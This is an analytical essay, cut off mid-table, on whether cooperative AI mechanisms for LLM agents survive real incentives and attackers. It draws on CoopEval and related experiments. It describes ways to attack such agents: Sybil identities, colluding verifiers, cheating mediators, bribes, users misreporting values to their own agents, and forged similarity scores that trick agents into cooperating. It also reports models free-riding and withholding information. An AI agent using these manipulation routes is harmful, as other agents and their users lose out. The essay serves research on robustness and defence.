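# Are cooperative AI techniques robust to real-world incentives and attacks, and how can that be tested?

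## The question and what robustness would mean

Cooperative AI is the part of AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out its scope in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and named credible commitment as one of the abilities agents would need. Researchers have since found many ways to make AI agents cooperate in simulated games, including repeated play, reputation, mediators, contracts and special training. These methods may not work outside simulation. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, that nobody could yet tell whether the field's techniques would hold up against the incentives and attacks that agents meet in practice.

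All six authors work in or around blockchains. Two are from Flashbots, which researches and builds software for transaction markets on the Ethereum blockchain, three are from the Ethereum Foundation, and one is from the investment firm Pantera Capital. They favour commitment devices, which let an agent bind its future action in a way others can rely on. They want these devices to run on blockchains and cryptography, so that no single company has to be trusted to keep the promise. Their employers have an interest in that remedy, which is a reason to examine it closely but much less of a reason to dismiss the question, since people without the same interest have raised it too. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complain that developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and ask for studies of how well tests match real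 deployments. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several cooperation mechanisms on LLM agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses actions toward a goal. They warn that simply encouraging models to be prosocial "may not be robust to real-world incentives", and they leave it to future work to test their own mechanisms against agents built to defeat them.

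### The dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents choose at the same moment, and the first number in each cell is A's payoff:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent defects when it takes the action that benefits itself at the group's expense. With the payoffs used here and by Tewolde and colleagues, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets 1 more by defecting in either case, and the same is true for B, so two self-interested agents both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

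Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

The incentives change when each agent can sign a binding promise to cooperate if the other signs too and to defect otherwise. Against an agent that has signed, signing earns 2 and refusing earns at most 1, so both signing is an equilibrium. This works only if the promise binds and the other agent knows that it does. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver in heavy traffic who will let another car into the lane only if that car can credibly commit to crossing the lane rather than staying in it.

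### What simulations usually grant

A simulated version of this game normally comes with a good deal of help that nobody mentions in the payoff table:

- The payoffs are known and fixed, and they include everything the agents care about. In the experiments of Tewolde and colleagues the instructions tell each model to maximise its own points, which is a standard assumption of game theory.
- Each agent has one identity and keeps it.
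- Records are truthful. If the history shows that an agent defected last round, it did.
- The mediator, a third party to which agents can delegate their choice or from which they take recommendations, is honest.
- Enforcement is perfect, so a contract always pays out and a penalty always lands.
- Partners are familiar, drawn from the same small set of models or the same training process.
- Nobody outside the game offers anyone inside it a bribe.

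Sun and colleagues point to learning algorithms that also assume access to the other agent's learning parameters. In deployment, that agent's owner may refuse to reveal them for commercial reasons. If the owner does reveal them, someone still has to prove that the agent is using them.

A first experiment can reasonably make these assumptions, since it has to hold something fixed. But it is a mistake to treat cooperation under all seven as evidence about a marketplace where several of them are false. Someone in that marketplace may also be able to make them false and earn money by doing so.

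### Who might attack

A threat model describes who may attack, what they can do and what they want. Security researchers draw up threat models in different ways. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, proposes a field devoted to threats that emerge or grow through interactions between agents. A survey, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), sorts threats partly by the boundary that information or authority crosses between trust domains, for example from agent to agent or from agent to tool. Sorting by attacker is more useful for a cooperation technique, because an attacker's position determines which of the technique's assumptions they can break and how much they stand to gain.

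The simplest attacker is a participant that has no special access and breaks none of the software's rules, but defects whenever it gains by doing so, for instance when other agents can't punish it in a later round. Participants can also attack by colluding, which means cooperating in a way that harms other agents.

One party may also run many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. An agent with a bad record can return under a new name, or fake agents can vouch for a real one. Sun and colleagues think identity checks are an impractical defense because software agents are more prone to this attack than humans are. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) assumes in its model of AI agent markets that agents lack persistent identities.

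The mediator is better placed to cheat than any participant. It sees what the others have committed to before the outcome is final, and it may be able to add its own move. For example, an auctioneer can read all the bids and then add a fake one to push up the price. On blockchains, the profit a party can earn from such a position by ordering, inserting or leaving out transactions is called maximal extractable value (MEV). A mediator can also take bribes, with little risk if no single agent can prove the cheating.

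The fourth attacker is the agent's own user, who is easier to overlook. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who hand a repeated game over to learning agents and only tell the agents what each outcome is worth. Users can gain by misreporting these values, even though the agents optimise on their behalf. In one game, a user has an action that is better whatever the rival does, and honest reporting earns that user 2. If the user instead tells the agent that an outcome really worth 1 is worth 5, the agent plays the inferior action half the time, and the rival's agent adapts in a way that benefits the user who lied. As the lie grows, the user's true payoff approaches 3.5. This requires no hacking, and both agents learn correctly from what they are told. When both users manipulate their agents in this game, both end up better off than under honesty,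 but in a model of two competing firms, both end up worse off.

The last case is an outsider, who has no payoff in the game. An outsider might jam the channel over which agents send their commitments, or pay an agent not to cooperate. With the binding promise described above, an agent that refuses to sign drops from 2 to 1, so any bribe larger than 1 makes refusal worthwhile, and the other agent also loses 1. An analysis of the payoff table alone would miss this, because the money comes from outside it.

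### Three meanings of robust

Calling a cooperative system robust can mean that agents do not gain by cheating (incentive robustness), that a determined attacker cannot do much damage (attack robustness), or that the cooperative behaviour carries over to new partners and settings (generalisation). A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

Game theorists already distinguish robustness to incentives from robustness to attacks. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Halpern (2008) calls an equilibrium *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* players gains by deviating, and *t*-immune if up to *t* players can deviate in any way they like without making the remaining players worse off. His example is a group at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each player gets 2. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and if anyone leaves, those who stay get 0. Staying is *k*-resilient for every *k*,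 because no coalition gains by leaving. But it is not even 1-immune, because a single agent that leaves through a bug, spite or an outsider's bribe leaves everyone who stayed with 0.

Nash equilibrium captures very little of this, because it considers one deviator at a time and only whether that deviator gains. In another of Halpern's games, everyone gets 1 if all play 0, but if exactly two players switch to 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. Any pair can profit by switching together, though no player can profit by switching alone. Theorists use a combined standard called (*k*, *t*)-robustness, which *Gamu Blue* (2024) states formally. It requires that no coalition of up to *k* players can raise any member's payoff, even while up to *t* other players behave arbitrarily, and that those *t* cannot harm the rest. A Nash equilibrium is the case *k* = 1, *t* = 0. For larger *k* or *t*,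 such equilibria are not guaranteed to exist. They can exist where the players have a trusted mediator, but that is one of the assumptions in doubt.

Generalisation has less to do with malice. Sun and colleagues describe agents that train together, settle on arbitrary conventions, and then fail when they meet a human or an independently trained agent. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe an extreme case in which a program reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if the code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither owner gains by submitting a different program. But two companies are unlikely to write the same program line for line, so the equilibrium is of little practical use. Conditions can matter as much as partners. Conitzer and Oesterheld also report a model of repeated play on a social network in which, as the parameters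 change gradually, the largest group able to sustain cooperation suddenly drops from all players to none. Testing at one setting would therefore reveal almost nothing about a nearby setting.

### Measuring the incentive to cheat

Of the three, incentive robustness has the clearest measure. Exploitability is how much a party can gain by best responding to a fixed strategy, compared with following the intended play. Write σ for the intended strategies of all players, σ₋ᵢ for those of everyone except player *i*, and *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s average payoff. The gain, in the form that *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) uses, is

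$$A_i(\sigma) = \max_{\tau_i} u_i(\tau_i, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)$$

where τᵢ ranges over everything player *i* could do instead. If both agents are meant to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain is 3 − 2 = 1 for each. At a Nash equilibrium it is zero for everyone.

Published exploitability figures are not always comparable. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software framework for learning in games, uses "exploitability" only for two-player games whose payoffs add up to a constant, and averages the two players' gains. Social dilemmas don't fit that definition, since the payoffs above add up to 4, 3 or 2 depending on the outcome. With more players, one can report either the sum of the gains or the largest gain. If two of three agents could each gain 1 by cheating, the sum is 2. The sum is also 2 if one agent could gain 2 and the others nothing, although the largest gain is twice as big. For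 safety, the largest gain seems the better measure. In large games nobody can calculate the maximum exactly, so researchers hold one agent's policy fixed and train another to do as well as possible against it. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes this method for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Training may miss the best attack, in which case the measured figure is too low.

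Agents can have low exploitability and still do badly. Mutual defection has an exploitability of zero, so exploitability has to be paired with a measure of how well the agents do. It also doesn't capture harm to the victim. An agent that defects on a cooperator gains 1, but the victim loses 2, falling from 2 to 0.

### When a penalty is enough

Most cooperation mechanisms try to bring the gain from cheating down to zero or below by attaching a cost to it. For a party that cares only about its average return, the basic deterrence condition is

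$$g < p \times F$$

where *g* is the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. Let an agent gain 1 by defecting, and let the system catch one defection in four. The penalty must then exceed 4. A penalty of 3 looks severe next to a gain of 1, yet its expected cost is only 0.75, and cheating still pays.

This version assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even when caught. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for holding firms in a supply chain to account through deposits they forfeit if caught lying, covers both this case and the case where detection also reverses the gain. In the second case, the cheat expects (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*, and in the example any penalty above 3 makes cheating unprofitable. *ECO/CPO-DAG* treats the stricter condition, where the cheat keeps the gain, as the safer design target. This is sensible because a gain that has left the system may be hard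 to recover.

If the system sometimes flags honest agents, the penalty needed to deter cheating rises. Deterrence then depends on the difference between a cheat's chance of being flagged and an honest agent's, as *BE-CTDE* (2026) shows for agents that put down deposits. For example, if the system flags 25% of cheats and 5% of honest agents, the difference is 20 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed five times the gain from cheating, ignoring any reward for staying unflagged.

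An attacker can target each term in the formula. The most obvious target is *p*, the chance of detection. In *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of autonomous agents, verifiers decide by majority vote, so if two of three collude, the chance of detection is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter cheating. A Sybil attacker avoids the penalty, *F*, by abandoning the identity that would have incurred it. The gain from cheating, *g*, may also rise above what the designer assumed. A penalty of 4 with one cheat in four caught deters any gain below 1, but it fails when an opportunity worth 50 arises. Sun and colleagues criticize systems that rely on monitoring and punishment for this weakness, and cite a loss of $20 million from incidents of this type. Most deployed commitment systems were of this kind when they wrote.

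Designers could respond by demanding very large deposits, but money locked in a deposit cannot earn anything elsewhere. *Tempting the Agent* raises the possibility that a large enough deposit makes honest business less attractive, and so increases the temptation to cheat. Its main result assumes this does not happen.

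## Four cooperation mechanisms compared in simulated games

A cooperation mechanism is a rule or service that designers add to an interaction so that self-interested agents can gain by cooperating. The most direct comparison of such mechanisms is CoopEval, a benchmark that Tewolde and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Earlier experiments had usually tested one mechanism in one or two games. CoopEval keeps the games and the language models fixed and changes only the mechanism.

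Tewolde and colleagues chose mechanisms over moral instruction because a platform's designer cannot control what other people tell their agents. Their mechanisms leave every agent free to act as it would have without them, and add no payoffs from outside the game. Talking beforehand or receiving a third party's recommendations is not enough alone to solve a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each agent still earns more by defecting.

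### How each mechanism works

Under repetition, the same agents play the same game many times and see what everyone did in earlier rounds. An agent that defects in one round can lose its partner's cooperation in later rounds. The agents must not know which round is the last, because they would defect in that round, with no future cooperation to lose. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The standard solution is to continue the game after each round with a fixed probability, δ.

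The simplest strategy that makes use of this is the grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Suppose B plays it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. If A always cooperates, it gets 2 a round and expects 2/(1 − δ) in total. If A defects at once, it gets 3 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation pays when

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{3-2}{3-1} = 0.5$$

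Tewolde and colleagues set δ to 0.8, which gives five rounds on average. A then earns 10 in total by cooperating and 7 by defecting. This advantage depends on the payoffs staying fixed. At the same δ, if A could earn more than 6 in a single round by defecting, the gain would outweigh everything A would lose later.

Under Reputation, each agent gets a new random partner every round and sees how that partner treated others. In the study's Reputation− version, the agent sees only the partner's own recent rounds. In Reputation+, it also sees what the partner's earlier partners had done, what their partners had done, and so on. If B defected on C last round, B may have cheated an honest agent or punished a known cheat, and other agents need C's record to tell which. An agent using the corresponding strategy labels every agent "good" at first and removes the label only from an agent that defects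 on a good partner. It cooperates with good agents and defects against the rest.

Mediation and contracts both need somebody to design the mediator or the contract, and here the agents do it themselves:

1. Each agent proposes one mediator or one contract.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and approves as many as it likes.
3. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw breaks ties.
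4. If the winner is a contract, each agent decides whether to sign, and the contract takes effect only if all of them sign.
5. The agents play the game once under the winning proposal.

A mediator in the study is a short public table. For each possible number of delegating agents, it lists the action that the mediator will play on behalf of all of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good table cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. A's payoffs are then:

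| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never earns A less than its other options, and it earns A more than they do if B also delegates. But if the table is badly designed, so that the mediator cooperates no matter how many agents delegate, A can earn 3 by defecting when B delegates, and delegation is no longer an equilibrium.

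A contract attaches a payment to each action. Suppose it awards 2 to any agent that cooperates, at the other agent's expense. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each keeps 2. If A defects while B cooperates, A's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and B's rises from 0 to 2. A now gets 2 by cooperating, whatever B does, and 1 by defecting. Such payments can also give one agent more than it would get from mutual cooperation without a contract, at another agent's expense.

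### What theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a single theorem that covers these mechanisms. It applies to any game in which a finite number of players each choose once, at the same moment, from a finite set of actions. Let *s*\* be a Nash equilibrium of the game, and let *a* be a combination of actions that every player strictly prefers to it:

$$u_i(a) > u_i(s^*) \quad \text{for every player } i$$

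Then the game with mediation or contracts has an equilibrium that gives the players the payoffs of *a*. So does the game with repetition or Reputation+, if δ is high enough. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that each player's strategy remains a best response at every point in the game, even after someone has departed from the plan, so it can't rely on empty threats. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *s*\* is mutual defection and *a* is mutual cooperation.

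The proofs all adapt the grim trigger, in which everyone plays *a* unless someone departs from it, and then everyone switches to *s*\*. With mediation, the agents all propose, approve and use a mediator that plays *a* if everyone delegates and *s*\* otherwise. With contracts, they agree on a payment larger than any gain a player could make by departing from *a*.

The guarantees for the tested versions differ more between mechanisms than this suggests. The agents saw only the last three rounds of history. For repetition and reputation with shortened histories, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on a threat that nobody would want to carry out. They prove only this weaker result for Reputation− with full histories, too. They describe the mechanisms as equally capable in theory, but mediation and contracts had the stronger guarantee.

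The theorem also does not exclude bad equilibria. If B will reject every contract and defect in every round, A can do no better than defect as well, so universal defection remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms. The theory does not determine which equilibrium real agents will reach, and the experiment was designed to find out.

### The games and the agents

Each of the four games tests a different difficulty. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest. In the Public Goods Game, three players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally, so a contributor gets back only 0.5 of the unit it put in. Each player ends up with 1.5 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

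In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. If they differ, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. When both name 5, either seller can gain by dropping to 4, and the same incentive to undercut remains until both name 2. The Trust Game is the only one in which the players have different roles. An investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business, and the partner decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the partner shares, each gets 10. If the investor invests and the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets 0. If the investor adds no money and the partner doesn't share, each gets 4.

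The grim-trigger calculation gives a minimum δ of 0.5 for the Public Goods Game, 0.25 for the Traveler's Dilemma and 0.625 for the partner in the Trust Game. All are below 0.8, so an agent that understood the incentives and expected others to play the grim trigger had reason to cooperate in every game. Three rounds of memory are also enough to give an agent that reason. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 but then loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95, over three rounds of punishment.

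The six agents ran on five models from 2024 or 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which was used twice, with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. They labelled the actions A0 and A1 rather than "cooperate" and "defect" to keep the models from relying on memorised strategies. Each model replied with a percentage for each action, and a program drew the action from those percentages. The researchers ran every repeated game for 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight, to match the 0.8 chance of continuing. This avoids the noise of games that happen to end early.

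The researchers ran every possible match-up of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. Three repetitions are too few to say much about any single match-up, as they acknowledge, so the averages across games and partners are more reliable.

### What the models did

The scores below use the same scale for every game, where 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are converted from the published average payoffs.

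| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

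Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though it contributed just a fifth of the time or so in the Public Goods Game. A general readiness to cooperate therefore explains little of the higher scores in the other rows.

Contracts have the best average, but repetition beats them in the Trust Game, and most of contracts' lead over mediation comes from the Public Goods Game. Repetition does poorly in that game, where an agent that withholds its contribution to punish one free-rider also punishes the third member of the group. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often defected in the first round of the Public Goods Game and the Traveler's Dilemma, when there was no earlier defection to punish.

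The reputation results were surprising. When partners changed every round, all the models except the two Gemini versions defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds in those same two games, so bad records accumulated early. In later rounds, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. This looks like punishment, but the models did not reciprocate cooperation. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

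In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents under Reputation− also earned less when another round was more likely, averaging 1.54 with a 70% chance and 1.32 with a 90% chance. Theory points the other way, because a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a later account of the project by its lead author, Tewolde, offers one possible explanation. Contracts state the changed incentives outright, while an agent under reputation has to read complicated histories and guess what they predict. This fits the lower score of Reputation+, which supplies more history, but it doesn't fit the results from Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator. There, agents under Reputation− earned 4.96 on average, against 3.67 with no mechanism, so histories of the same format evidently did not stop the models from cooperating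 when they had no temptation to defect.

Much of the success of mediation and contracts came from letting participants vote on proposals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, the proposed mediators made joint delegation a Nash equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time, and in the other two games the rate was about 22 percentage points lower. In the Public Goods Game, 94% of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. In most games, at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70% to 90% of the time. A group could therefore do well with only one good proposal, as long as the other members recognised it. Mediation scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote.

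Average payoffs can also hide individual losses. In the Public Goods Game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. The uncertainty around Claude's figure is large (±0.62), but its low payoff is consistent with Tewolde and colleagues' observation that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Averaged over all four games, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, which is possible only because it received payments from other agents. Contract proposals were weakest in the Trust Game, where the players have different roles. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) likewise found that LLM agents negotiating their own terms in a bargaining task do poorly when their positions are unequal.

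### What selection does to the population

These scores assume that all six agents are equally common. In a real market, users would drop agents that earn little and switch to agents that earn more. Replicator dynamics is a standard model of such a process, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. In the form that *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies to LLM agents,

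$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left[(Ax)_i - x^{\top}Ax\right]$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of type *i* in the population and the left-hand side is the rate at which that share changes. The matrix *A* holds each type's payoff against every other type, so (*Ax*)ᵢ is what type *i* earns on average against the current population, and *x*ᵀ*Ax* is the average over everyone. A type grows if the bracket is positive. Tewolde and colleagues use a version that moves in steps:

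$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,e^{\eta f_i}}{\sum_j x_j\,e^{\eta f_j}}$$

where *f*ᵢ is type *i*'s current average payoff and η, the learning rate, is 0.1. They start with equal shares and run 1,000 steps.

Suppose a population starts as half unconditional cooperators and half unconditional defectors, and agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once per step. At first, cooperators earn 1 on average and defectors earn 2. After one step, the cooperators' share falls from 50% to 47.5%. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators whatever the mix, so after 100 steps only about one agent in 22,000 still cooperates.

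Without a mechanism, selection also reduced cooperation in the CoopEval population. It removed GPT-4o, the one model that sometimes cooperated, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. But the score rose from 0.587 to 0.992 with repetition, from 0.695 to 1.000 with mediation and from 0.801 to 0.999 with contracts. Reputation has no figure because an agent's payoff under it depends on the histories of the whole group, and Tewolde and colleagues saw no sensible way to build the table of match-ups that the selection method needs.

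The reversal occurs because the effect of selection depends on how common cooperators already are. Suppose a population contains grim-trigger players and unconditional defectors, and each round has a 0.8 chance of being followed by another. Two grim-trigger players earn 10 each in total, and two defectors earn 5 each. When the types meet, the grim-trigger player earns 4 and the defector 7. If *x* is the share of grim-trigger players, they average 4 + 6*x* and the defectors average 5 + 2*x*. Grim-trigger players therefore spread if they start above 25% of the population and die out if they start below it. Every run in the study began with an equal mix of the six agents, which evidently included enough cooperators for cooperation to grow. Cooperation might die out in a marketplace that opens with mostly exploitative agents.

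Part of the improvement also comes from removing weak players. In the equal mix, GPT-4o scored 0.243 under mediation, largely because it did not delegate reliably, while both Gemini versions scored above 0.85. The average rises as such weak agents become rare, even if no agent has learned to resist exploitation.

### From six models to an attacker

Tewolde and colleagues read the selection results as a sign that the mechanisms are robust against strong language models. This is fair for the six models they tested, but an attacker is a harder test because it could use a strategy outside that set. Replicator dynamics only changes the shares of strategies that are already present, so it can't introduce new ones. Even if none of the six agents would gain by switching to another's strategy in the final population, a seventh strategy could still gain a lot. Exploitability is the gain from the best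 response among all the strategies an agent could play, and the six tested are a very small sample of those.

A population can score a perfect 1 and still be vulnerable to defectors. Suppose that some agents play grim trigger and the others cooperate unconditionally. Everyone cooperates and earns 10, so selection favors neither type. A newcomer that always defects earns 7 from each grim-trigger player and 15 from each unconditional cooperator. Its average exceeds the residents' 10 when unconditional cooperators make up more than 37.5% of the population. The score would not reveal this weakness until a defector arrived.

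Experiments that let new strategies appear have had less uniform results. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes one by Vallinder and Hughes in which LLM agents played a repeated donation game over ten generations. The higher-earning half survived each generation, and new agents wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The design cannot separate the effect of selection from the habits of the model that writes the new strategies. The results still suggest that the outcome depends on which new strategies enter, a factor that CoopEval holds fixed.

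The size of the stakes may also matter. Making every payoff ten times larger speeds up the replicator equation but doesn't change the outcome. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) shows that scaling does change the outcome in a model of a finite population whose members imitate each other with some randomness. With tiny stakes, cooperative and defecting rules coexist almost by chance, but as stakes grow, unconditional defectors invade. The language models tested in that paper showed less unconditional defection at higher stakes, though the comparison is only descriptive because they were fixed agents and did not evolve.

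CoopEval also assumes true records, fixed identities, an honest mediator and perfect enforcement, as simulations usually do, and its results depend on these assumptions. At δ = 0.8, the grim trigger deters defection because a gain of 1 leads to a future loss of 4. If the record revealed only one defection in four, the expected loss would drop to 1, no more than the gain, and would no longer deter defection. An agent might even benefit from returning under a new name, since the models were kinder to partners without a history than to partners that had just cooperated. A mediator with its own interests could deviate from its table. If a defector can refuse to pay what it owes under a contract, it keeps its 3 and the cooperator gets 0, as in the original dilemma.

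Besides the lack of purpose-built attackers, Tewolde and colleagues state several other limits. Contracts may be too complicated for weaker models, since in Stag Hunt they were the only mechanism that failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B to cooperate reliably. Transfers between agents are sometimes impossible, as when the thing to hand over is worth much less to the recipient. They add that the study compares particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. The vote may account for much of the success of mediation and contracts, and reputation might do better if agents could agree on a shared norm for judging records. The focus on particular implementations seems the most important caveat for anyone choosing a mechanism, because the results for reputation, 0.321 and 0.227, are easy to misread as applying to reputation in general.

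*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a follow-up from the same project, told agents how similar their partner's decisions were to their own, on the theory that an agent has reason to cooperate with a near-copy of itself. Reported similarity generally raised cooperation, with drastic differences between models. But Gemini, Grok and Qwen3-30B cooperated even when the message said the similarity score was unavailable. According to Tewolde, cooperation also changed little when the scores came from random controls instead of meaningful evaluations. Someone who could forge the score could therefore easily get these agents to cooperate.

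CoopEval's tests of the four main mechanisms against deceptive and exploitative agents are still in progress. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) already applies the approach to a simulated marketplace, with attackers whose prompts the experimenters optimised.

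## Agents trained to cooperate and partners that exploit them

The mechanisms in CoopEval change the rules around an agent. Developers can instead change the agent itself, so that it cooperates even when defecting would benefit it more. They can ask for cooperation in the prompt, fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), or alter the reward that the agent learns to maximise. Such an agent needs no mediator or enforcement to cooperate, but it will meet agents whose owners did not make them cooperative.

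### The choice of agent is a dilemma too

The problem is clearest when an agent's rewards are altered. Suppose agent A values each point that B earns at *w* points of its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, A loses 1 point by cooperating and B gains 2, so A cooperates if 2*w* > 1, or *w* > 0.5. This condition doesn't depend on what B does, so A cooperates even if B always defects, in which case A gets 0 points each round and B gets 3.

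Agents with this reward behave like the unconditional cooperators in the earlier selection example, so they earn 1 less than selfish agents whatever the mix of the two. Each gets 2 from another prosocial agent and 0 from a selfish one, so they do better than under universal defection only if they make up more than half the population. Users and developers who pick agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma of their own, because everyone would gain if all adopted prosocial agents, but each user would earn more by switching to a selfish one.

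In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) rewarded one of two learning agents with the sum of both agents' payoffs. The equilibrium moved to one in which that agent cooperated and the other defected.

Prompting agents to cooperate is easier than training them to, but it may not work even when agents lose nothing by cooperating. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested groups of ten copies of a model, giving each copy different pieces of information and tasks that required several pieces. There was no penalty for sending a piece, and the prompt told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of what perfect play achieves, OpenAI's o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%. Automating half of the exchange helped to show why. When software answered all requests, o3 reached 95%.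 When software made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%, so its main failure was in sending information that others needed. The cause is less clear for o3-mini, which answered about 95% of requests in ordinary runs but fell to 17% of perfect play when software made the requests. The large number of automated requests may have been part of the problem.

A small bonus for each truthful answer helped the models that withheld information. But a bonus changes the payoffs, as cooperation mechanisms do, and prosocial prompting was supposed to make that unnecessary. The next user can also replace a prompt, a weakness that no experiment with cooperative instructions can reveal.

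### Free-riding by reasoning models

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that more capable models are not more likely to cooperate on their own, so greater capability may not make up for unreliable instructions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents running on the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60% before the members split it equally. Agents first chose between a group with no sanctions and one whose members could spend tokens from a separate allowance of 20 to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. If everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, each agent ends a round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.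 The prompt named no goal, so the experiment measured what the models do by default.

The researchers counted an agent as a free-rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The free-riding rate was 69% for o1-mini and 51% for o1-preview, two early OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. It was 0% for all four models without such training, including Llama-3.3-70B, which contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens. The third reasoning model, o3-mini, had a rate of 7% at its low reasoning setting, 0% at medium and 30% at high, so more reasoning did not steadily produce more free-riding. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting come from single runs, so the evidence is strongest for o1-mini.

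At its high setting, o3-mini also did badly despite contributing an average of 12.6 tokens. It earned only about 37 a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if everyone had free-ridden. Punishment is probably the reason, since each token spent on it lowers the group's total earnings by four.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning more directly. In its game, four players each start with 100 points and either keep or contribute all of them. Contributions double and the group splits the total equally, so a contributor gets back 50 of its own 100. GPT-4o played a single round in each of 100 trials and contributed in 96. When Li and Shirado made it write out 15 reasoning steps first, it contributed in 33. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again also reduced cooperation, by about 58%.

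Differences in training cannot explain these drops, because the model stayed the same, but the procedure might. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one published example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", a goal that was not in the original question. The list of steps may therefore have caused some of the selfishness.

Li and Shirado also compared existing models in pairs, with 100 trials for each entry:

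| Model without / with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperated without / with | Public goods: cooperated without / with |
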